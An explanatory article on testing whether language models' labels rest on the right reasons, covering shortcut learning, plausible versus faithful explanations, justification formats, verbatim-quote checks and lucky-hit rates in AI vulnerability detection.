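# Using a language model's own justifications to check whether it is right for the right reason

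## Why a correct label is not enough

People often use language models to classify inputs. For example, a model may judge whether documents support or refute a claim, or whether a function in a program is vulnerable or safe. The model's answer is its label, and the usual way to evaluate the model is to count how many of its labels match those of human experts. This count does not measure how the model reached its labels. A model can produce a correct label by reading the input carefully, but also by guessing, or by misreading the input and happening to get the right answer.

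One way to find out why a model chose a label is to ask it for a justification, meaning the grounds it gives for its answer, whether as free text, quoted passages or step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is a chain of thought. The passages, facts or code lines that a justification points to are its cited evidence. A person or a second model then reads the justification and decides whether it is good. But "good" can mean several things, and a justification can easily be good in one sense and not in another.

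### A verdict from one word

In an invented example, the claim "The Harlow Bridge never carried road traffic" comes with two sentences of evidence: "The Harlow Bridge opened to people on foot in May 1931" and "Buses and lorries began crossing it that August." The correct label is "refuted" because of the second sentence.

Suppose the people who wrote the false claims in the training data mostly did so by negating true sentences. The word "never" then appears mainly in refuted claims, and a model can learn to answer "refuted" whenever it sees the word. This model labels the Harlow Bridge claim correctly, along with most other "never" claims by the same writers, so its test score looks fine.

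If an investigator rewords the claim as "The Harlow Bridge only ever carried people on foot", the correct label stays the same, but the cue is gone and the model switches to "supported". If the investigator instead keeps the original claim and replaces the bus sentence with "The council barred all vehicles from it until its demolition", the claim becomes true, but the model still answers "refuted". These changed versions of the input are called counterfactual inputs, and they let the investigator check whether the model's label changes when it should.

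This cue occurs in real data. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. It also points to similar artefacts in fact verification.

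### Shortcut learning and the HANS test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such failures under the name "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Its examples come largely from vision. An image classifier that seemed to recognise cows failed on cows away from grassland because its rule depended on the grass. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

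An ordinary test set cannot expose this, as a toy experiment in the same work shows. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the two classes, so rules based on any of them score equally well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

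The best-known test of this kind for language is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built for NLI in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They guessed in advance which shortcuts a model would learn from MNLI, then generated sentence pairs on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer. The broadest shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, so that "The doctors visited the lawyer" would entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." A narrower version accepts only an unbroken run of the premise's words, so that "The senator near the lawyer danced" would entail "The lawyer danced." The narrowest accepts only a complete grammatical unit of the premise, so that "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept." MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts, since its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the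 lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

McCoy and his co-authors trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four scored well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difficulty of the sentences alone does not explain this gap. Three linguists scored 97 percent on a sample, and crowd workers scored only 76 percent but did about equally well on both kinds of pair. Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data removed most of the failure, which suggests that it came more from the data than from the models' limited capacity. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT generalized to some of them and scored zero on others.

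Newer models do much better on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, with no task-specific training, scored 91 percent on MNLI and 82 percent on HANS, compared with 84 and 52 percent for a fine-tuned BERT. But fine-tuning can still produce the old pattern in a more recent model. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 92.0 percent on MNLI and 99.9 percent on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer, but 39.2 percent on the pairs where overlap misleads.

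In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of each system's above-chance performance remained. (If guessing gives 33 percent, a system that falls from 90 to 62 percent has kept about half.) Systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also built 368 new items, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. When the researchers instead deleted function words, including "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept less of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others.

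Yet the same models scored 93 to 98 percent on the intact cue-free items, so they can draw the inference without a cue. In 2019 the worry was that models could not do the task at all. The narrower worry now is that they may not draw the inference when a cue is available. This is harder to detect, because the inference and the cue lead to the same label, so the score cannot show which one a model used.

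### Asking for the reason

Explanations might separate the two routes even if labels cannot. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, an NLI dataset of some 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers highlighted the words that mattered for each label, then used them to write an explanation. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and a hypothesis in which the adult walks away empty-handed, the label is "contradiction" and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Such an explanation can serve as a reference reason, which is the reason experts or documents give for why the label is correct. These explanations are imperfect references, since the researchers' own audit found an error rate of nearly 10 percent.

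They then trained models that never saw the premise. Without the premise there is no inference to make, so any success must come from cues in the hypothesis. The label model got 66 of 100 test items right, while the explanation model got about 7. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a similar label accuracy, 61.6 percent, for another model that never saw the premise, and argues that the baseline to beat is this figure rather than the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

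A model that relies on a shortcut can produce correct labels far more easily than correct explanations, which is the best argument for asking a model to explain its labels. It also means that many correct labels will come with bad explanations. When Camburu and colleagues trained a model on full pairs to give both a label and an explanation, it labelled 80 of 100 items correctly, but only about 35 percent of its explanations for those 80 were correct.

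A correct label is a lucky hit if its justification gives a wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, reports that 30.3 percent of correct verdicts were lucky hits. It describes one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rightly called a function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The actual bug was a `strncpy` call, which the model praised as good practice. A developer who trusted this report would probably fix the wrong line.

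Better models less often reach a correct label for the wrong reason, but this improvement can fail to show up in accuracy at all. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected falsified definitions about equally well with its reasoning mode on (96.1 percent) and off (96.2 percent). Its explanations were almost always correct with reasoning on, but some were wrong with it off.

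Training a model to explain its answers does not reliably stop it from relying on shortcuts. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) compared models trained only on labels with models also trained to write rationales. Training on rationales tended to make models more robust to spurious correlations when data was scarce and less robust when it was plentiful. The models were small by present standards, so the direction of the effect may not hold for larger ones. But the result does show that a model can learn to write good reasons without learning to use them.

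### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplied two terms for judging a justification. A justification is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it describes the model, and faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its label. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about justifications that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the model's real reasons.

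Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with correct answers does not help, since a faithful account of a mistake will look bad in that comparison. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the system works.

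A correct explanation is some evidence against a shortcut, since the e-SNLI result shows that a shortcut hardly ever yields one. But this evidence is limited, because it shows only that the system as a whole can produce the right reason. In the e-SNLI model that gives both a label and an explanation, one component picks the label and another then writes an explanation to go with it, so the explanation can't have influenced the label. The fact it mentions may have influenced the label, or the label may have come from a cue while the explanation came from a proper reading.

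A model's written reasoning can also explicitly justify a shortcut. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave Gemini Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and asked whether the professor had recommended the bankers. The model's step-by-step analysis described the two sentences as syntactically identical and ended with the label "entailment". This error is easy to catch because the label is also wrong.

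Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so a critic can always find some input on which it misdescribes the model. They prefer to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### Three questions

Most confusion about justifications clears up once three questions stay separate.

- Does the cited evidence support the label? Evidence supports a label if, read on its own, it gives good grounds for that label.
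- Is the stated reason the correct one, that is, does it match the reference reason?
- Did that reason drive the model's output?

The answer to any of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. The table pairs four justifications for the correct verdict on the Harlow Bridge claim, "refuted", with what actually happened inside an imagined model.

| What the model writes | What produced the label | Evidence supports label? | Reason correct? | Reason drove output? |
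|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the bus sentence: "Buses and lorries crossed it, so it carried road traffic." | The word "never" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quotes both sentences: "People walked across it, and walkers are road traffic." | The belief that walkers are road traffic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quotes only the pedestrian sentence: "Buses and lorries crossed it." | The bus sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
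| Quotes only the claim: "Claims with 'never' are usually false." | The word "never" | No | No | Yes |

The justification about walkers reaches the right label by luck, and a check on the quoted evidence alone would pass it because the quotations include the bus sentence. The remark about "never" is fully faithful but would persuade nobody. The top entry is the dangerous one because any reader would approve it.

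### What can answer them

A reader who knows nothing about the model can check whether the evidence supports the label by comparing the quoted sentences with the claim. Checking whether the justification is correct also takes only reading, but the reader needs a reference reason to compare it with. Without one, the reader risks judging only how plausible the justification is.

It helps to ask about the qualities of an explanation one at a time. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, asked raters separately whether an explanation supported the label, whether its content was factually correct, and whether it gave a valid path to the label. On commonsense questions, one model's explanations scored clearly higher than another's on all three questions. But giving a classifier those higher-rated explanations as extra input did not improve its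 performance.

Reading thousands of justifications is slow, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model prompted to assess another model's output (a practice called LLM-as-a-judge). Lu and colleagues, for example, had GPT-5 compare each stated root cause with the recorded one and return "match" or "mismatch". Researchers commonly measure agreement between two raters, human or machine, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people who checked a sample of GPT-5's verdicts had a kappa of 0.85 with each other.

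Neither a person nor a judge model can tell from reading a justification whether the stated reason drove the output. Suppose two models both write the sentence about buses and lorries, but one based its label on the bus sentence and the other on the word "never". Their justifications are identical, so a reader can't tell which model used which cue, and models do sometimes leave the real cause out of what they write.

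We can tell the two models apart by their behaviour. If we replace the bus sentence with the one about the council barring vehicles, the model that used the evidence changes its label and the other does not. A related measure, simulatability, is how well an observer who has read a justification can predict the model's answers to related inputs. An observer who believed the justification about buses would predict "supported" after the swap, and would be wrong about the model that relied on "never". The internal computations that lead from input to label can also provide evidence of what a model relied on.

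Ravuru and Srivastava show why such tests are useful. A cue can correlate with a label in the data without the model depending on it. So they had a language model edit each cue out of real examples while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's confidence in the associated label fell. Of ten suspected cues in MNLI, BERT depended on nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples, depended on six. RoBERTa did not depend on the cues for "contradiction" that BERT depended on.

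## Ways of asking a model to justify its label

The way an investigator asks for a justification affects what a checker can learn from it. The table below shows eight common requests, all applied to the Harlow Bridge claim except `root_cause`, which uses an invented C function that copies a user's name into an eight-byte buffer. The outputs are also invented. Two rows differ in whether the label comes before or after the reasons. The rest differ in the form of the reasons and work with either order.

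| Format | Sample prompt | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Label, then explanation | "Answer 'supported' or 'refuted', then explain." | "Refuted. Buses and lorries crossed the bridge." |
| Reasoning, then label | "Work through the evidence, then give the label on the last line." | "It opened to walkers in May. Buses and lorries followed in August, and they are road traffic. Refuted." |
| Quoted spans | "Give the label and copy out the words that decide it." | "Refuted: 'Buses and lorries began crossing it'." |
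| Free-text reason | "Give the label and your reason in one sentence." | "Refuted, since a bridge that buses use carries road traffic." |
| Structured field | "Fill in `verdict` and `root_cause`." | `verdict`: vulnerable; `root_cause`: copies the name without checking its length |
| Ranked list | "List up to three reasons, most important first." | "Refuted. 1. Buses crossed it. 2. Lorries crossed it." |
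| Because ... despite | "Complete: '[label] because ... despite ...'" | "Refuted because buses and lorries crossed it, despite its opening to people on foot." |
| Counterfactual | "Give the label and the smallest edit to the evidence that would change it." | "Refuted. Change 'Buses and lorries' to 'Schoolchildren'." |

### Before or after the label

A conventional language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. For an input Q, reasoning R and label A, the probability of the output is P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R) if the model reasons first, and P(A | Q) × P(R | Q, A) if it answers first. When the model answers first, the label depends only on the input, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. The model then computes the explanation from both the input and the label, so it is explaining that particular label.

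A checker can still judge whether an explanation written afterwards makes a good case for the label, but a model will also make a good case for a label it did not choose. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) made worked examples for prompts from items that the model had got wrong. They gave the same model the correct label and had it write a step-by-step explanation. On average, these explanations were more useful in the prompts than the ones the model had written for its own wrong labels.

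Reasoning written before the label can influence it, sometimes greatly. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, gave Qwen2.5-7B three sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems and asked for the answer either before or after the reasoning. The model lost up to 67 percent of its accuracy when it answered first. They repeated the comparison with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts from a blank passage and fills it in over many steps, fixing the most probable tokens first. LLaDA can therefore fix its reasoning before its answer even when the answer comes first in the text. Its answer was fixed by about step 10 of 256 on simple additions, but only at about step 203 on the hardest formulas. LLaDA lost less than 15 percent of its accuracy when the answer came first, so the loss seems to come from fixing the answer early, not from its position in the text. Training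 also matters, since Dream, a diffusion model derived from a conventional one, lost up to 46 percent.

Yet reasoning written before the label often doesn't change it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer immediately. The forced answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32 percent is an average over four kinds of task, including choosing a software tool, where the answer hardly ever changed. But even on multiple-choice questions, about half the answers never changed. A chain of thought that precedes the label may therefore justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

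A justification written after the label may still accurately describe how the model reached it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text correctly describes the model's decision process. Only text written before the label can be causally faithful, but text written before or after it can have explanatory faithfulness, which is what matters for checking whether the stated reason drove the output.

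Asking a model to reason before it gives a label can also make the label less accurate. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed a model a picture and three statements, exactly one of them true. Its error rate fell from 9.2 to 5.0 percent when it had to name the true statement before explaining rather than after. Of 500 answers, 29 went from wrong to right, 8 from right to wrong, and 2 from one wrong statement to another. In a second model, 3.2 percent of the reason-first outputs ended before an answer.

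*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes how reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In one case, the model argued that an orange element in the picture was attached to a metal pitcher and so did not count as a separate object. It then rejected a true statement that it had accepted when it answered before reasoning. Perhaps reasoning helps when the answer takes several steps to compute and hurts when the model can read the answer directly from the input. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested the same model on both kinds of task.

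Siegel and colleagues found that models tend to give their labels higher probabilities after writing an explanation, because the label is then conditioned on that text. A high probability may therefore mean only that the label fits the explanation. Many current models also reason in a hidden channel before they write anything visible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 13 of their 14 models this way in *Verifiable by Construction*. Even when such a model puts the label first in its visible reply, the label may depend on hidden reasoning that the explanation may not repeat.

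### Quotes that a program can check

A quote has an advantage over other justifications because a program can check whether it is genuine. If the string is not in the source, the model has altered it or made it up.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models pass this check. They wrote 222 synthetic clinical questions, supplied relevant sections of four practice guidelines, and told each model to attach a short verbatim quote to every clinical claim in its answer. A program then searched the cited section for each quote, accepting exact matches and two looser kinds. A "normalised" match may differ from the source in capitals, spacing, dash or quotation mark style, or the guideline's reference markers. An "elided" match contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side must occur in the source in the same order. The table gives the results for seven of the models as percentages of each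 model's quotes.

| Model | Exact | Normalised | Elided | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 94.5 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8 | 3.1 | 7.3 | 66.2 |

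The seven models not shown all scored between 97 and 100 percent in total. Exact quotation is therefore nearly solved for strong models but still a problem for some light ones. Without the looser matching, a checker would have rejected nearly a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes because of formatting differences.

A quote can be genuine without fully supporting the claim it is attached to. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one genuine quote to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. In one answer it advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, and the quote covered the aspirin and its purpose but not when to start it. The quotes were incomplete partly because the prompt asked for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the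 share of fully supported claims rose by 11.3 percentage points on average. The quotes grew about 27 percent longer, and nearly as many were genuine.

For labels such as "positive" or "negative", the quoted span is often a few words of the input, which researchers can compare with the words that people mark. *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) makes this comparison for four open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Each model first labelled a text. If the label was correct, the researchers asked the model which words supported it. They also applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that works backwards through the network from the output and gives each input token a relevance score.

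On English film reviews, three of the models agreed with the human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, and the fourth, Mixtral, at 0.32 to 0.35. The words that LRP ranked highest matched the human choices little better than chance. News articles about forced labour were harder, with agreement between models and people ranging from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and on which sign of forced labour it had to find. Agreement was lowest for a sign that the models labelled with only 39 to 65 percent accuracy.

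This makes the models' own choices more plausible than LRP's, but not clearly more faithful. Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell. It fell by a similar amount whether the model, LRP or the human annotators had chosen the words. Since the annotators knew nothing about how the models worked, a good result on this test may show only that the model can pick out words that matter for the task.

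Justifications also need a length limit. Without one, the models marked about 80 percent of the tokens in the film reviews, where people had marked about 30 percent, so Brandl and Eberle had to state a maximum for each review. A model that quotes nearly everything is bound to include the deciding words, so the checker learns nothing from it. Similarly, when Siegel and colleagues asked for more comprehensive free-text explanations, the models mentioned more of the words that had changed a label, but also more of the words that hadn't.

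### Free text, fields and lists

Unlike a quote, a free-text reason can state the inference that connects the quoted text to the label. A checker needs that inference to catch a model that quotes the right sentence but misreads it, like the one that took walkers for road traffic. However, the checker must then compare meanings instead of strings. A model can also write something like "The evidence contradicts the claim", which is true of every refuted claim and gives the checker no specific reasoning to check.

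A field such as `root_cause` requires the model to make that commitment. Lu and colleagues needed a stated cause of this kind to identify the lucky hits. But a single field has room for only one reason, so it leaves out any second bug the model found and any doubt about which of two causes was the real one. A ranked list has room for both, and shows whether the model ranked the correct reason first or fifth. However, a long list may include the correct reason by luck, so ranked lists need their own scoring rules. The ranking is also only the model's statement of what mattered most, and nothing in the list confirms it.

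Requiring a rigid format can make the label itself less accurate. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved 60 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems with an ordinary chain of thought and 51 percent when it had to reply in JSON, a standard format of named fields (a difference small enough to be noise). It solved 34 percent when the prompt demanded many redundant fields, and 10 percent when it had to reply through a function call, which in practice left no text outside the call's arguments. The drop came mostly from the lack of room to reason, and the JSON syntax did little harm. A model that reasons in a hidden channel may well avoid this problem.

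Asking a model for evidence does not always reduce its accuracy. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when to act, when to ask a question and when to relax a requirement. Adding an evidence field to the JSON reply raised accuracy from 94.6 to 97.6 percent in one comparison and from 90.6 to 94.2 percent in another. It made almost no difference on a subset where accuracy was already above 99 percent. Of the 2,160 replies with evidence, 2,094 passed a separate check of that evidence.

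### Evidence on the other side

Most of these formats ask only for reasons in favour of the label. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) examines whether a model's explanations also mention the evidence against it. DeepSeek-R1 labelled and explained film reviews (IMDB), news items (AG News) and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies (WikiOntology). To identify the evidence independently of DeepSeek-R1, Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. In a linear classifier, each word adds to or subtracts from the score of a class, so Patil could list the five words in a text that most supported the class and the five that most contradicted it. Patil then measured what share of each list appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. The percentages below use logistic regression as the classifier.

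| Dataset | Supporting words, label correct | Supporting words, label wrong | Contradicting words, label correct | Contradicting words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| IMDB | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

On all three datasets, explanations of wrong labels mention fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil takes this as a sign that explanations track real evidence in the text and are not just made up afterwards.

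DeepSeek-R1 may instead be arguing for its own label whether or not it is right, which would produce much the same table. In Patil's description of the scoring, words count for or against the class that the linear classifier predicted. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 calls a review negative and the classifier correctly calls it positive. The "contradicting" words are then the negative ones, which are the words one would cite to defend DeepSeek-R1's mistake. Either way, the cues come from another classifier, so the result cannot show what DeepSeek-R1 relied on.

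The contradicting words do seem to affect the model's labels, though. Its accuracy on the AG News items was 87.7 percent after deleting them, against 85.4 percent after deleting random words. Compared with random deletion, this corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. Evidence that can lead a model to the wrong label is worth asking for, and a prompt that only asks the model to defend its label is unlikely to elicit it.

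A model can be asked to justify its label with a "because ... despite ..." statement, which gives the evidence for the label and then the evidence against it. The checker can see whether the output acknowledges the opposing evidence, and whether the "despite" half is actually the stronger one. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses this format to explain judge models that screen prompts for harm. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. The explanation was that the question was harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". Whoever wrote the judge's criteria can use the "despite" half to identify the missing exception.

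In their system, however, a separate model, not the judge, proposes the concepts for each side, because many judges can output only a verdict. Another model then keeps only the concepts that match the words identified as influential by LIME, an attribution method. A statement written by the labelling model itself has not been checked this way. The format also doesn't show how much weight each side carried, and a model that must fill in "despite" may produce an objection where there is none.

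A counterfactual self-explanation is more specific because it names an edit and predicts its effect. A checker can verify just by reading that the edit is small and that it would change the correct label. In the bridge example it would, because schoolchildren on foot are not road traffic. To find out whether the edit also changes the model's own label, the checker has to rerun the model. A model that answered "refuted" because of the word "never" would fail this test. Even if the edit does change the model's label, it shows only one thing the label depends on, and there may be others.

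### What to ask for

The evidence favours a request with separate fields, each of which suits a different check. For the bridge claim, a good reply might look like this:

```
{
  "quotes_for": ["Buses and lorries began crossing it that August."],
  "quotes_against": ["The Harlow Bridge opened to people on foot in May 1931"],
  "reason": "Buses and lorries are road traffic, so the bridge carried some.",
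  "label": "refuted"
}
```

A string search can check both lists of quotes against the input, once differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation are removed. The prompt should ask for passages that cover every point of the reason, and should set a maximum length so that the model cannot copy out the whole input. The reason gets its own field because a person or judge model has to compare it with the reference reason, and a single sentence is easier to compare than a paragraph with quotes mixed in. The model should be allowed to leave the list of contrary quotes empty. If it includes any, the checker can assess whether the reason addresses them.

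A model with no hidden reasoning also needs room to reason in free text before the first field. The safest way to decide whether the label or the reason should come first is to run both orders on a few hundred items with known labels and count how many answers each order corrects and how many it makes wrong, as Hoque and Hossain did. If the label is more accurate when it comes first, the investigator can put it there, but must then treat the reason as an explanation written afterwards.

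## Comparing the stated reason with a known correct one

Once a model has given its reason in a separate field, an investigator can compare it with a known correct one. The investigator writes a reference reason for each item, collects the model's label and reason, has a judge model compare the two reasons and return "match" or "mismatch", and counts the correct labels whose reasons do not match. Software vulnerabilities suit this procedure well because developers who fix a bug usually leave a public record of what was wrong.

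### Building the reference reasons

Lu and colleagues started from CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For each one, they found the code change that fixed the bug and gathered the official description, the changed lines and the developers' discussion, sometimes including screenshots. GPT-5 condensed this material into a short description of the root cause, which had to connect the condition that triggers the bug to the operation that goes wrong. Official descriptions alone are usually too brief to make that connection.

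Since a model wrote these references, people had to check them. GPT-5 marked 94 entries as having conflicting or insufficient evidence. Two of the researchers reviewed those, settled 14 and discarded 80. They also worked out the causes of the vulnerabilities in 100 other entries without seeing GPT-5's versions, and agreed with GPT-5 on all of them. The main test used only these 114 entries, each with a vulnerable function and its patched version, for a total of 228 code samples.

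### Deciding whether two reasons match

Ten models each received every sample twice, once with a basic prompt containing the code and its context, and once with a guided prompt that also named a type of weakness and asked whether the code had it. GPT-5 then judged the 4,560 replies by comparing them with the references.

The judge's instructions allowed different wording and a different line of argument, but required a verdict of mismatch if the reply gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function, path or check, left out an essential causal link, or gave only a generic explanation. In the earlier `strncpy` example, the recorded cause is a read past the end of a buffer, but the model's reply named an unchecked write in another call, so it is a mismatch.

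This rule covers only the root cause, so a reply can match even if some of its intermediate steps are false. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), whose examples come from physics problems, applies a much stricter rule to chains of thought. Its annotators marked the earliest false statement, even if the model later corrected it or it did not affect the answer. The same text could pass one test and fail the other, so their error rates are not comparable.

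### Counting lucky hits

A true positive is a vulnerable function that the model labels vulnerable. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, define the lucky-hit rate over these cases:

lucky-hit rate = true positives with an inaccurate reason ÷ all true positives

In one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of 100 vulnerable functions but gave an accurate reason for only 36 of the 80. The other 44 were lucky hits, which made up 55 percent of the functions it flagged.

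Alternatively, an investigator can count every lucky hit as a miss. A confusion matrix sorts a model's labels into true and false positives and negatives. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, used a version that also takes the reason into account, and Lu and colleagues adopted a similar one:

| Code | Model's label | Model's reason | Ordinary count | Stricter count |
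|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Matches the reference | True positive | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Does not match | True positive | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Not considered | False negative | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Not considered | True negative | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | Wrong about the repaired bug | False positive | False positive |
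| Patched | Vulnerable | Raises another concern or recognises the fix | False positive | True negative |

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model finds. Under the stricter count, it becomes the share that the model finds and explains correctly:

reasoning recall = detection recall × (1 − lucky-hit rate)

For DeepSeek-V3.2, this gives 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. The model also flagged 45 of the 100 patched functions. If all 45 count as false positives, its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), falls from 71 to 40 percent.

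The stricter matrix still overstates the model's precision. It counts lucky hits as misses, which removes them from the precision calculation and leaves 36 correct alarms out of 81. But a developer would have received all 125 alarms, and only 36 of them, or 29 percent, identified the documented bug.

Some researchers also use the stricter count in training. In the rubric of *From SFT to RL* (2026), a reply that flags vulnerable code but misidentifies the cause is "partially incorrect". The training reward treats such a reply as a wrong prediction, so the model gains nothing by guessing "vulnerable" without finding the bug.

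### How often the reason is wrong

Lu and colleagues' figure of 30.3 percent comes from 725 wrong reasons among 2,394 correct verdicts. The share was 34.6 percent with the basic prompt and 26.1 percent with the guided one. A human check of the judge suggests that the true figures are slightly lower. The ten models, the newest from 2025, ranged from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B to DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. Grok-4 was one of the strongest, but 30.5 percent of its correct verdicts with the basic prompt still had a wrong reason.

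The 30.3 percent is a share of all 2,394 correct verdicts. These must include some patched functions that the models correctly called safe, because the models saw vulnerable code only 2,280 times (114 functions, two prompts, ten models). The figure is therefore not a lucky-hit rate in Sun and Meng's sense, and the rate among true positives alone could well be higher.

The lucky-hit rate was far higher for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the basic prompt, its detection recall was over 80 percent and its reasoning recall was under 10 percent, which implies a lucky-hit rate above 87 percent. A model can get this result by calling nearly everything vulnerable. The gap between detection and reasoning was smaller but still large for Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which had F1 scores of around 60 to 65 percent for detection and 29 to 50 percent for reasoning. Even the best models gave sound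 reasons for both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function in fewer than 30 percent of pairs.

The researchers read 400 replies and sorted the errors into 12 kinds, then had GPT-5 classify all 2,846 mismatches. Most errors were misreadings of what the code does or faulty arguments. For example, a model might list the evidence for a bug and ignore a check in the code that rules it out. Models less often invented variables or functions. A string search like the one used to check quotes would therefore miss most of these errors, because the cited code exists.

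Later systems seem to do better. On a separate set of 114 samples, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the ten, had reasoning F1 scores between 67 and 76 percent, depending on the prompt. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can look up the rest of a program, scored 78 and 81 percent in an exploratory test.

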